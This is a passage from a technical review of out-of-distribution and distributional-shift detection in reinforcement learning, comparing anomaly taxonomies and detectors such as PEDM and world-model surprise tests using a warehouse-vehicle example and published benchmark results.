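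Common terms can also help researchers find methods in other fields. Haider and colleagues argue that covariate shift is already well understood for agents, because methods for detecting sensor noise apply directly to most of them. An engineer who recognises a faulty camera as a case of covariate shift can draw on decades of work. Familiarity measures have also moved between fields. For example, the Mahalanobis distance was already in use for image classifiers when Zhang and colleagues applied it to Atari agents. However, they did this before there was an agreed translation of the terms, using actions as the classes, so researchers can sometimes borrow methods without a common vocabulary.

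Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, offer the most explicit translation. They define three tasks:

- Sensory anomaly detection identifies changes in the observations that the agent receives, where the underlying dynamics stay the same. Such a change may turn a fully observable task into a partially observable one.
- Semantic anomaly detection identifies changes in the transition function $P(S' \mid S, A)$.
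- Generalized out-of-distribution detection identifies any type of anomaly in the environment, including sensory and semantic ones.

Dust on the vehicle's camera is thus a sensory anomaly, and the polished floor is a semantic one. Nasvytis and colleagues tested for sensory anomalies by adding noise to the observations and for semantic ones by adding noise to the states. They made the noise at each step depend on earlier noise because real faults such as dust persist.

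Nasvytis and colleagues explain in their appendix why they thought new definitions were necessary. Danesh and Fern had drawn nearly the same distinction, between "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies, but researchers outside reinforcement learning do not use those terms. Haider and colleagues had taken "semantic" from Yang and colleagues and restricted OOD detection to semantic anomalies. Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no meaningful term for detecting changes in observations, although much of the earlier research had concentrated on them. The objection is only partly fair, because Haider and colleagues do call such changes covariate shift and sensory anomalies, even though they don't count them as OOD.

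The appendix also wrongly states that Müller and colleagues never use the term "out-of-distribution detection". They use it for image classification and discuss Danesh and Fern's problem by name, but they call their own task anomaly detection.

### Testing the translation

The main difficulty is the word "semantic". For the food classifier, a cat is a semantic anomaly because it is a new kind of thing. The polished floor contains no new kind of thing, but it counts as a semantic anomaly because its lower friction changes the dynamics. Suppose the operator then paints a no-entry sign on the floor, and the vehicle has never encountered one. The sign changes the vehicle's camera images but not how it moves. Under the 2024 definitions the sign is a sensory anomaly, like dust on the lens, even though its meaning is what matters. An image classifier with no class for the sign would face a semantic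 shift. Someone who uses "semantic" as it is used in image classification will therefore mislabel both the polished floor and the sign.

A closer counterpart to changed dynamics in supervised learning is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which machine learning researchers often call concept shift. Here the input $X$ is a state and action, and the label $Y$ is the next state. A vehicle that brakes at the 12 m mark stops at 12.5 m on the dry floor but at 13 m on the polished floor, so the same input has a different correct answer. In the image example, this would be like people starting to use the label "sandwich" for hot dogs. Yang and colleagues define their two shifts through $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ separately, so their scheme has no name for concept shift. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed "semantic shift" as a familiar term for a change that the original scheme leaves out.

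Nasvytis and colleagues justify their terminology with the example of a hailstorm, in which ice distorts a car's camera images and makes the road slippery. They want terms that can distinguish these two effects, but their definition of a sensory anomaly requires the dynamics to stay the same. Under a literal reading of this definition, the storm as a whole is only a semantic anomaly. To describe it as both, one has to treat it as two perturbations that happen together. That is reasonable, but it means that the terms apply to individual effects rather than events.

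Changes in the distribution of starting states have no clear place in the definitions. In the grid experiment by Sedlmeier and colleagues, the altered configurations moved the agent's starting position and the goal. The state included the goal's position, so the only change was in where episodes began. The sensors worked and the dynamics were the same. Nasvytis and colleagues call this group's detector the first practical one for reinforcement learning, but the grid test does not fit comfortably into either of their two kinds of anomaly. Their version of the MDP, $(S, A, P, R)$, has no starting-state distribution. If the change counted as sensory because an agent that starts elsewhere receives different observations, a vehicle with perfect sensors would have a sensory anomaly whenever it began its shift at a new dock.

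Their MDP includes rewards, but their definitions of sensory and semantic anomalies do not. If the operator decides that the vehicle must no longer cross the packing area, the policy may now be wrong even though what the vehicle senses and how it moves are unchanged. It is unclear whether this counts as an anomaly, because the formal definition of generalized OOD detection covers "any type of anomaly", while the introduction to the definitions limits the task to "either of the two". Haider and colleagues are clearer. Their $\Gamma$ can perturb any aspect of the MDP, but a perturbation should affect the transition function to count as semantic, so a change in rewards alone would not qualify.

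Leaving rewards out has a practical defence. Müller and colleagues note that an agent often receives no rewards after deployment, because computing them would require human supervision or expensive monitoring. A detector that receives only states and actions then cannot detect the operator's new rule. This is a good reason not to expect detectors to find changes in reward, but a weaker reason to leave those changes out of a definition of what can go wrong, because an engineer still has to plan for them by other means.

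The terms are also of limited help in comparing results. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, density estimation detected an abrupt shift in the observations almost perfectly, but none of the eight detectors did well when the observations arrived late. Both faults are sensory anomalies by the 2024 definition, so a detector's success on sensory anomalies is little evidence that it would detect a delay.

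### Use of the terms in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have adopted the terminology only in part. *DEEDEE: Fast and Scalable Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, by Aljaafari and colleagues, uses all three terms, but it shares an author, Christian Schroeder de Witt, with the 2024 paper. DEEDEE's title still contains Danesh and Fern's older phrase, although the detector is also meant for sensory anomalies.

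*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, also distinguishes sensory from semantic shift. It gives the example of an agent that trains in daylight and then operates at night for sensory shift, and a change in tyre friction for semantic shift. But it defines sensory shift by transitions whose probability at run time differs from their probability during development. A change in friction also alters those probabilities, so the survey's example of semantic shift would also count as sensory under this definition.

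Mittag and colleagues cite the distinction but sort their own faults into observation, temporal, distributional, action and dynamics anomalies. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* uses test names such as "correlation break" and "dynamics scaling". It reports that DEXTER, the detector Nasvytis and colleagues introduced, had an AUROC of 0.874 on dynamics scaling but only 0.757 and 0.668 on two tests with a correlation break. The detector has been easier to reuse than the vocabulary, and names for specific faults make it easier to see where the detector does badly.

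Wibowo and colleagues argue that broad labels such as "distributional shift" and "OOD conditions" do not identify which part of the interaction changed, and that robustness to one kind of change is no evidence of robustness to another. They instead name the component that changed, such as the starting-state distribution or the rewards.

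## Classifying changes by the part of the environment that changed

Haider and colleagues warned that terms such as "novelty region" allow several readings. In their 2021 poster, they proposed describing each disturbance by the element of the MDP that it alters, rather than trying to make those terms more precise. If the vehicle starts work at an unfamiliar dock, an engineer can write that $\mu_0$ has changed without first deciding whether the dock is novel or out of distribution.

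### The hazards of a warehouse vehicle

The poster applies this idea to its warehouse vehicle and seven hazards that were absent during training. The hazards are interaction with workers, interaction with other robots, a changed warehouse layout, several goals, an unusual starting position, malfunctions and noisy sensors. For each hazard, Haider and colleagues mark the elements of the tuple $(S, A, R, P, \mu_0)$ that it affects. They mark two elements each for workers and other robots, one for malfunctions with a second in brackets, and one for each of the other four hazards.

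They call this mapping straightforward and expect it to make safety problems easier to detect and handle, because engineers can treat each problem separately. For example, varying the starting positions in training can prepare the vehicle for unusual starting positions, but not for a worn brake.

Noisy sensors fit the tuple badly. Noise changes what the vehicle's sensors report, but not where the vehicle is or how it moves. The tuple is defined for an agent that sees the state itself, so it has no element for sensor readings, and the hazard has to be classified under an element that describes something else.

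Describing the environment instead of the agent also makes agents easier to compare. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) point out that if novelty means a difference from an agent's past experience, two agents face the same novelty only if their experiences were identical. Two vehicles trained on different routes, for example, could never take quite the same test. In their framework, novelty is a difference between two environments, whether or not any agent has noticed it. They distinguish R-transformations, which alter the dynamics (e.g. a polished floor), from T-transformations, which alter how scenarios arise, including the starting states and the measure of performance (e.g. a new dock or a new rule for scoring deliveries).

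### Five components of a single step

Wibowo and colleagues divide the interaction more finely, and they include the sensors. They start with the joint probability of everything that happens in one step: the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. The chain rule of probability allows us to write this as

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, o, a)\, p(r \mid s, o, a, s').$$

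Two assumptions shorten the expression. Once we know the state and the action, the observation tells us nothing more about the next state. Dust on the camera may make the vehicle brake too late, but it does not affect how far the vehicle slides once it brakes. The reward likewise depends only on the state, the action and the next state. This leaves

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

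Each factor corresponds to a component with its own generating function, the mechanism that produces it.

| Component | Factor | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | $p(s_0)$ | The vehicle starts work at a new dock |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | Dust settles on the camera |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | Engineers move the trained network to a chip that rounds its numbers |
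| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Someone polishes the floor |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | The operator starts to penalise crossing the packing area |

The state factor is a separate component only at the start of an episode, because the transition dynamics produce every later state. Starting positions and rewards, which did not fit clearly into either sensory or semantic anomalies, each have their own component.

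Policy implementation, the least familiar component, is the set of conditions under which a computer turns the agent's learned parameters, $\theta$, into actions. Wibowo and colleagues separate these conditions from $\theta$ itself. Rounding, removing parts of the network to save memory, or running it on different hardware can change the chosen action while $\theta$ stays the same. Changes in $\theta$ do not count as a shift, because they are the learning that the shift is supposed to test.

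### What counts as a shift, and when it happens

On this account, a distributional shift is a difference between the joint distributions before and after a change, for given policy parameters. At least one generating function must differ. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's surroundings keep changing, but no shift occurs because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start to move at random, or two cells at a time, the transition dynamics have changed and a shift has occurred. A forklift that has always patrolled the warehouse is therefore part of the normal environment, even though it keeps moving.

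The definition also excludes differences caused only by learning, such as a vehicle coming to prefer the southern aisle. Wibowo and colleagues treat changes in trajectories, visitation distributions and returns as possible effects of a shift, never as its source.

They use "OOD" only to describe when a change happens. In the OOD regime, the change happens between training and evaluation, as when someone polishes the floor the night before the vehicle starts work. In the non-stationary regime, it happens during ongoing interaction, for instance while the vehicle is driving and still learning. In the combined regime, conditions differ between training and evaluation and also change within at least one of them. "Out of distribution" therefore doesn't specify which component changed or how unfamiliar the result is, so a full description needs both the regime and the component.

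Changes in several components cannot cancel out in the joint distribution, although they can hide each other from an agent that sees only its observations, as when someone mirrors the camera and also reverses how often the vehicle starts on each side. Wibowo and colleagues also require that a change affect situations that actually occur. If someone polishes an aisle that the vehicle never enters, the transition function changes, but the joint distribution stays the same because the vehicle's steps are unaffected. For another vehicle that uses the aisle, the same floor produces a shift. Their definition therefore depends more on the agent than the one by Molineaux and colleagues, for whom the two buildings differ whether or not the vehicle uses the aisle.

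The next table compares the marks on the 2021 poster with one possible assignment to the five components. The assignment is a reconstruction and does not come from Haider and colleagues.

| Hazard | Marks on the poster | Possible assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers interacting with the vehicle | 2 | Initial-state distribution (where they stand at first) and transition dynamics (how they move) |
| Other robots interacting with the vehicle | 2 | The same |
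| Changed layout | 1 | Initial-state distribution or transition dynamics |
| Multiple goals | 1 | Initial-state distribution or reward mechanism |
| Unusual starting position | 1 | Initial-state distribution |
| Malfunctions of the vehicle | 1, and 1 in brackets | Transition dynamics for a worn brake; policy implementation for a faulty processor |
| Noisy sensors | 1 | Observation mechanism |

The right component for a change in layout or goal depends on whether the state includes that layout or goal, so the mapping is less straightforward than it appears in the poster.

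### One grid, five changes

Classifying changes by component is useful if agents respond differently to changes in different components. Wibowo and colleagues tested this on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and it saw only the cells around it. They compared three standard learning methods. DQN estimates the return of each action and learns from stored past experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, using fresh experience. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

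Each agent trained for 250 episodes under constant conditions. The experimenters then changed one component and let the agent continue learning for another 150 episodes:

- For the initial-state distribution, they moved the agent's starting positions from the bottom of the grid to its right side.
- For the observation mechanism, they shifted the agent's view by one cell along both axes, with cells that left one edge reappearing at the other.
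- For the policy implementation, they rounded the numbers from which the agent chose its action to multiples of a fixed step.
- For the transition dynamics, they made the obstacles move one cell at every step.
- For the reward mechanism, they raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1 and cut both the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1.

They repeated each condition five times and also ran every method without a change. This comparison matters because some agents were still improving. PPO's average success rate was higher after the rounding than before it, but it would have risen further without it.

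To summarise each response, Wibowo and colleagues introduce a shift adaptation score (SAS) between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{G}{1 + L}, \qquad G = \sqrt{Z_{\text{end}} \cdot Z_{\text{final}}}, \qquad L = (1 - Z_{\text{end}})(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}}) \cdot \frac{T_{\text{rec}}}{150}$$

Here $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end of the 150 episodes, and $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is how far it has risen from its lowest point. $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of episodes the agent takes to return to a success rate of 0.90, set to 150 if it never does and to zero if it needs no recovery. $L$ therefore penalises slow recovery, mostly when the agent also ends with a low success rate. For DQN with moving obstacles, the average values were $Z_{\text{final}} = 0.844$, $Z_{\text{end}} = 0.912$, $T_{\text{rec}} = 91$ and $\Delta_{\text{rec}} = 0.252$. $G$ is then 0.877 and $L$ is 0.040, which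 gives a score of 0.844. The average of the five separate scores was 0.837.

The remaining quantity, $Z_{\text{final}}$, starts from the average success rate after the change, $Z_{\text{post}}$, and moves part of the way towards the average over the last 50 episodes before it, $Z_{\text{pre}}$:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}})$$

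Oddly, this adjustment can give a higher value to an agent that lost more. An agent that stays at 0.5 throughout has a $Z_{\text{final}}$ of 0.5, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 has 0.63. The adjustment therefore tends to favour DQN, which had a success rate of 0.958 before the changes, against 0.813 for A2C and about 0.73 for PPO. The plain success rates after the change, which the table gives in brackets, are therefore worth reading beside the scores.

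| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 (0.440) | 0.578 (0.556) | 0.733 (0.756) |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 (0.804) | 0.446 (0.585) | 0.386 (0.458) |
| Initial-state distribution | 0.449 (0.553) | 0.716 (0.724) | 0.569 (0.593) |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 (0.867) | 0.736 (0.820) | 0.777 (0.807) |
| Reward mechanism | 0.657 (0.747) | 0.605 (0.626) | 0.544 (0.679) |

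Of the three algorithms, PPO did best and DQN worst when the view shifted. With moving obstacles, the order was reversed. Both orders also hold for the plain success rates. A designer who tested only with moving obstacles would choose DQN, even though it coped worst with a shifted view. This is the best evidence in the experiment for testing components separately.

PPO's lead under rounding is much less convincing. It had the lowest success rate of the three methods after the change, and it came first only because the score also rewards quick recovery and good final performance. The three scores are also close. Wibowo and colleagues warn that results varied widely between runs and that several differences between methods are small compared with this variation. With five runs per condition on one grid, the large reversals are more reliable than the exact ranking in each row.

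The rows are also hard to compare because the changes differ in size. Moving every obstacle is not equivalent to rounding a few numbers, so the table cannot show that changes in dynamics are generally worse than changes in implementation. Even within the policy implementation row, the same rounding step may affect the algorithms differently, because the rounded numbers are estimates of return for DQN and preferences between actions for A2C and PPO.

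Wibowo and colleagues also measured the immediate drop in success rate after each change, before the agents could learn from it. Their success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes, so one failure can lower it by at most 0.02. The largest mean drop over five runs was 0.020, for DQN with new starting positions. This is the maximum possible, so DQN must have failed the first episode after the change in every run. The measure is too coarse to show much about agents that cannot keep learning, which is the usual case after deployment.

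### Evidence from two benchmarks

To study agents that do not learn after the change, Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from two existing benchmarks. One of them, Robust-Gymnasium, includes a test of PPO on a simulated running robot, with random noise added to either the observations or the actions. Without noise, the agent's return was 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced it to 901 (a loss of 84 per cent) when added to the observations, and to 3,790 (a loss of 34 per cent) when added to the actions. At 0.15, the losses were 89 and 47 per cent. Equal standard deviations may not be equally strong disturbances, but a test with noisy actions alone would have given a misleading impression of this agent's robustness.

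Agents trained with reward noise of 0.10 scored 6,812 when evaluated without noise, 18 per cent more than the baseline. This result compares agents with different training and does not measure how a finished agent copes with a new reward. A finished agent does not use rewards to choose its actions, so a change in the reward mechanism can affect its score but not its behaviour. If the agent continues to learn, as in the grid experiment, the change can also affect its behaviour. The component and the regime are therefore less independent than the taxonomy's two-part description might suggest.

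The other benchmark, RL-ViGen, tests agents that learn from images. The table gives the success rates (%) of three learning methods on simulated robot-hand tasks under the harder version of each change.

| Method | Training | New colours | Moving background and lighting | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

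Wibowo and colleagues assign the new colours to the initial-state distribution, the moving background to the transition dynamics and the new camera view to the observation mechanism. Of the three methods, PIE-G performed best with new colours and moving backgrounds but worst with a new camera view. All three changes are "visual", so a single visual test would have hidden this reversal. The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs, but the later scores come directly from the benchmark.

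Results from the same benchmark also show that changes to the same component can affect performance very differently. In a driving simulator, the method SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 in the easiest new weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues assign both the weather and the roads to the initial-state distribution, because the simulator sets them at the start of an episode. An engineer who knew only that SVEA was robust to a change in the initial-state distribution could not tell whether it would work on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to name the specific changes they tested as well as the component.

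Some changes in RL-ViGen affect several components at once. When the experimenters replaced one robot arm with two other models, the arm's movement and appearance both changed, and all seven methods lost between 75 and 84 per cent of their return. It is unclear from this result whether movement or appearance caused the loss.

Wibowo and colleagues then classified eleven experimental protocols from other studies, none of which changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. They chose the studies as illustrations, so the result doesn't indicate how often researchers test these components, but it shows that a method can gain a reputation for robustness without any test of its sensors or hardware.

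### Sorting changes by their effect on solutions

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) classifies changes partly by how they affect the best solution. It is a set of grid worlds with doors, keys and lava, in which the experimenter changes the rules at a chosen point in training. For example, a yellow key opens the door at first, but later only a blue key does.

The scheme classifies changes along three dimensions. The first is whether a change concerns objects or the agent's actions. The second is whether it alters a property of a single thing, such as whether a door is locked, or a relation between things, such as which key fits which door. The third is how it affects the length of the best solutions. A "shortcut" novelty makes them shorter, a "barrier" novelty makes them longer, and a "delta" novelty leaves their length the same, though the agent may have to fetch a different key.

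| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | An unlocked door now needs a key | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Actions | The agent must repeat the pick-up command | The agent can handle blue objects but no longer yellow ones | Each forward command moves the agent two cells |

The taxonomy by Wibowo and colleagues would classify most of the eleven examples in NovGrid as changes in transition dynamics. Locking a door and unlocking it both change the transition dynamics, but they have opposite effects. A vehicle that meets a new barrier will probably fail, and its operator will notice. If a shortcut opens instead, the vehicle can keep using its old route and never find the shortcut.

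Balloch's later dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, contains evidence that this difference matters. It compares PPO with Dreamer, which trains inside a learned neural model of the environment, and with WorldCloner, the dissertation's own method, which learns explicit rules instead. When a different key opened the door, Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When lava became harmful, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally quickly, and PPO never regained the best performance. When lava became harmless, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut. All three changes affect the dynamics, yet Dreamer adapted first to one and never adapted to another. The dissertation's summary figures average only three runs, so they are only suggestive.

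The scheme leaves out several hazards from the 2021 poster. Balloch and colleagues treat sensors as part of the environment, but none of their examples is a sensor fault, and they exclude changes to the agent's rewards. Such changes are hard to exclude in practice. In the dissertation's version of the lava world, the agent loses 1 point for stepping on lava before the change, but lava is safe afterwards.

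A change's effect on solutions also depends on the task. Removing a shelf may shorten the trip from the dock to the north wall but leave a trip along one aisle as it was, so the same removal is a shortcut for one delivery and a delta for another. Assigning the label requires knowing the best solutions before and after the change. Solution length also doesn't measure danger. On the polished floor, the best route may contain the same cells as before, but a vehicle that brakes at its usual point may hit a shelf.

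### Objections to classifying by component

Classifying a change by component requires knowing its source. Researchers know the source in an experiment because they chose it, but an engineer in a working warehouse may know only that deliveries have started to fail. A slippery floor, a dusty camera and a faulty processor can all make a vehicle miss its stopping point. Wibowo and colleagues state that their taxonomy cannot identify the cause in such cases and leave the problem to future research. Haider and colleagues likewise call identifying and reacting to changes "a separate problem". Setting this problem aside is reasonable for people planning tests, because they can work through the list of components before anything has gone wrong. But the limitation weakens the poster's claim that isolating a hazard makes it easier to detect, since an engineer can isolate a hazard on paper without having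 any signal that distinguishes it from other hazards.

The classification also does not measure the size of a change. Any difference in a generating function that affects the agent's steps counts as a shift, so a floor that adds a millimetre to the stopping distance gets the same label as one that adds five metres. Some measures of the distance between the old and new distributions also fail to separate these cases. Total variation distance, for example, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If the vehicle always stopped at exactly 12.5 m on the dry floor and now always stops at 12.501 m, or always at 17.5 m, the distance is 1 in both cases because the old and new outcomes do not overlap. A measure that accounts for the difference in metres would separate them, but it would not show whether there is a shelf at 13 m.

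Wibowo and colleagues reply that researchers should report the degree of each change where one exists, and that the shift adaptation score measures the agent's response. They also acknowledge that labels such as "easy" and "hard" do not define a common scale across components. The score cannot serve as one either, because it depends on both the severity of the change and the agent's ability.

The most serious difficulty is that the same physical change can belong to different components, depending on how the designer defines the state. If the vehicle's state is only its cell, removing a shelf changes the transition dynamics, because driving north from the cell just south of the shelf now has a different result. If the state also includes a map of the shelves, the transition dynamics stay the same, and removing the shelf changes the initial-state distribution, because the episode begins with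 a different map.

A designer can treat the polished floor the same way, by adding its friction to the state. One fixed rule then gives the stopping distance for every value of friction, and polishing changes only the value at the start of the episode. If the state is detailed enough, nearly every lasting change in dynamics becomes a change in the initial state. Wibowo and colleagues avoid this by adopting a convention that the factorisation itself does not require. They count a layout or background colour that stays fixed during an episode as part of the initial state, but count changes in mass and friction as changes in dynamics.

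Classifying action noise involves a similar choice. Wibowo and colleagues assign this noise in Robust-Gymnasium to the transition dynamics because they take $a$ to be the action before the noise. In their formal definitions, however, $a$ is the action the agent executes. Under that definition, the noise comes between the policy and its action, so it could equally belong to policy implementation.

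Engineers can assign each change to a component according to the state representation they have adopted, which makes results consistent within one study. Claims of being "robust to changes in transition dynamics" can be compared between studies only if both teams also publish what they included in the state and what they meant by an action. These definitions make the description of each test precise, but they don't provide a classification of hazards that holds for every model of the warehouse.

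Finally, the approach does not cover unfamiliar places in an unchanged environment. In the 20 unexplored aisle cells, the floor, sensors and rewards have not changed. No generating function differs, so entering these cells is not a distributional shift, even though the vehicle has no experience there. Wibowo and colleagues recognise a related gap for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, where the learned policy may visit states that the data do not include. They exclude this gap from their five components and propose to describe it alongside them in future work. An engineer who uses the taxonomy as a checklist therefore still needs to record where the agent has been.

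## Testing transitions against a model of the training environment

On the polished floor, the vehicle's sensor readings before it brakes are all familiar, and only the result of braking is new. The boundary of the training domain can therefore also be defined by results, so that an agent has left the domain when its actions no longer have the consequences they had in training. In MDP notation, $P_{\text{deploy}}(s' \mid s, a)$ then differs from $P_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, a)$ for some state and action that the agent encounters.

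The argument for this position is that training fits a policy to the consequences of its actions. The vehicle learned to brake at the 12 m mark because braking there stopped it at 12.5 m. As long as braking there has the same result, what it learned still applies, even if someone has repainted the walls. As in the classification by component, an aisle with the same floor counts as unchanged, so it is inside the boundary even if the vehicle has never explored it.

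Engineers rarely know the transition probabilities, so the detector has to learn them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the finished policy in the training environment and record each state, action and next state.
2. Train a model $f_\theta(s, a)$ to predict the next state.
3. Apply the model to recordings it was not trained on, and use the errors to choose a threshold $\tau$.
4. After deployment, predict the outcome of each action, compare it with the state that follows, and raise an alarm if the score reaches $\tau$.

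If the model predicts that the vehicle will stop at 12.5 m and it stops at 13 m, the squared error is 0.25. Haider and colleagues test each step separately because learned models predict the next state well but become much less accurate over many steps.

### An ensemble of possible outcomes

A model that predicts a single next state will make large errors wherever chance plays a part, as on the worn patch where the wheels slip on one pass in ten. Haider and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Each of its five neural networks predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for every component of the next state. Training minimises

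$$-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}.$$

The second term penalises errors more heavily when the predicted distribution is narrow. The first term stops a network from reducing that penalty by predicting a wide distribution everywhere. As in other bootstrap ensembles, each network trains on its own resample of the data.

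To score a transition, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and keeps the smallest error among the 1,000:

$$h = \min_{b,k} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \left(\hat{s}^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

Here $b$ indexes the networks, $k$ the draws and $i$ the components of the state. One good prediction is enough to avoid an alarm. If the networks predict a stop at 12.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the highest of 1,000 draws will be around 12.66 m, so a stop at 13 m still scores about 0.12. With unlimited draws, the smallest error would approach zero even for an abnormal transition, but Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 draws per network.

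The detector was tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, running, pushing an object and reaching for a target. The disturbances changed the mass of the robot's body, scaled, offset or added noise to its actions, or applied an external force. Minor disturbances altered the original values by 1 per cent, and severe ones by up to 100 per cent. The table gives AUROC, and its last column comes from a separate comparison of scoring rules.

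| Task | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | Best baseline, severe | Variance of the predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

The scores for minor disturbances are close to chance, which Haider and colleagues accept because the agents' rewards barely changed. The best baseline was always the distance to the nearest recorded neighbours. In every task except Reacher, the best version of this baseline compared whole transitions $(s, a, s')$, so much of the benefit may come from including the action and its outcome, which doesn't require a neural network.

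On CartPole, severe disturbances reduced the agent's reward by only 2 per cent. The agent corrected for them and stayed in familiar states, so density measures had little to detect. PEDM did best because the disturbances changed the immediate effects of the agent's actions. But Haider and colleagues had described a severe disturbance as one that should harm the policy's performance, and many of the CartPole alarms were for changes that the agent could handle.

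PEDM also detects faulty sensors, because noisy readings do not follow one another as the model predicts. On an older benchmark with four kinds of sensor fault, its average AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across seven tasks. An alarm could therefore come from a bad position sensor on the vehicle rather than a change in the dynamics of the warehouse.

The threshold was hard to set, which these averages don't show. Haider and colleagues set it at the highest error in five normal episodes, which gave an F1 score of 0.92 on CartPole but 0.60 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes are 1,000 steps long, compared with 150 to 200 for the other tasks, so its maximum came from far more data and was too high. Using the mean error instead raised HalfCheetah's score to 0.83 but lowered CartPole's to 0.62. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) sets the threshold five standard deviations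 from the average error in the normal environment.

A later comparison suggests that the ensemble adds little to the prediction error of a single network. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested both on four kinds of fault in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.917, against 0.911 for the prediction error of one ordinary network, which took less than a hundredth of the time to score a transition. The paper's own detector reached 0.958. It compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state, but it did about as well without the second model. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging the score over 20 steps. For faults of medium severity, averaging raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and delayed the alarm from 2.2 to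 6.2 steps after the fault.

### Imagined and observed states

PEDM assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict the next one, but this assumption fails for an agent that receives only camera images. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) use agents that already have a suitable model. Their main example, DreamerV2, learns a compact internal description $z_t$ of its surroundings and trains its policy on predicted sequences of these descriptions. It can predict $z_t$ from the history $h_t$ alone, or estimate it from $h_t$ and the new image $x_t$ together.

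The detector measures how far apart these estimates are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. It raises an alarm when the following inequality fails:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)] \le \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)]$$

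The symbol $h_0$ stands for an empty history. Each term measures how far the full estimate diverges from one made with less information. The left side uses the estimate from history alone. The right side takes the divergence from the estimate that uses neither source and subtracts the divergence from the estimate that uses the image alone. Suppose that on an ordinary trip these three divergences are 1, 10 and 3. The inequality holds, since 1 is less than 10 − 3 = 7. If workers have removed a shelf and the values become 8, 10 and 5, it fails, since 8 is more than 10 − 5 = 5. Because the image is unexpected, the estimate from history alone is further from the full estimate, which raises the left side. The image can also be hard to interpret on its own, which lowers the right side.

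The test has no threshold to tune, which Zollicoffer and colleagues consider important because tuning requires some idea of the changes to come. But the inequality still fixes the sensitivity, and it provides no way to choose a false alarm rate. The false alarm rate was at most 0.01 in every normal environment they tested. An older detector by Danesh and Fern averaged about 0.3 on the Atari games and the simulated robots, even after tuning.

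Detection was often immediate. When cars in the game Freeway became invisible, the average delay was below 0.01 steps and AUROC was at least 0.99. The AUROC figures use only the left side of the inequality, so only the delays and false-alarm rates test the complete rule. Changes in physics gave mixed results. For a walking robot on a floor with altered friction, AUROC was 0.961 in one setting and at least 0.99 in the other. For a four-legged robot with altered damping, AUROC was 0.512 and 0.507, close to chance, with delays of around 90 and 113 steps.

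### Missing data or changed dynamics

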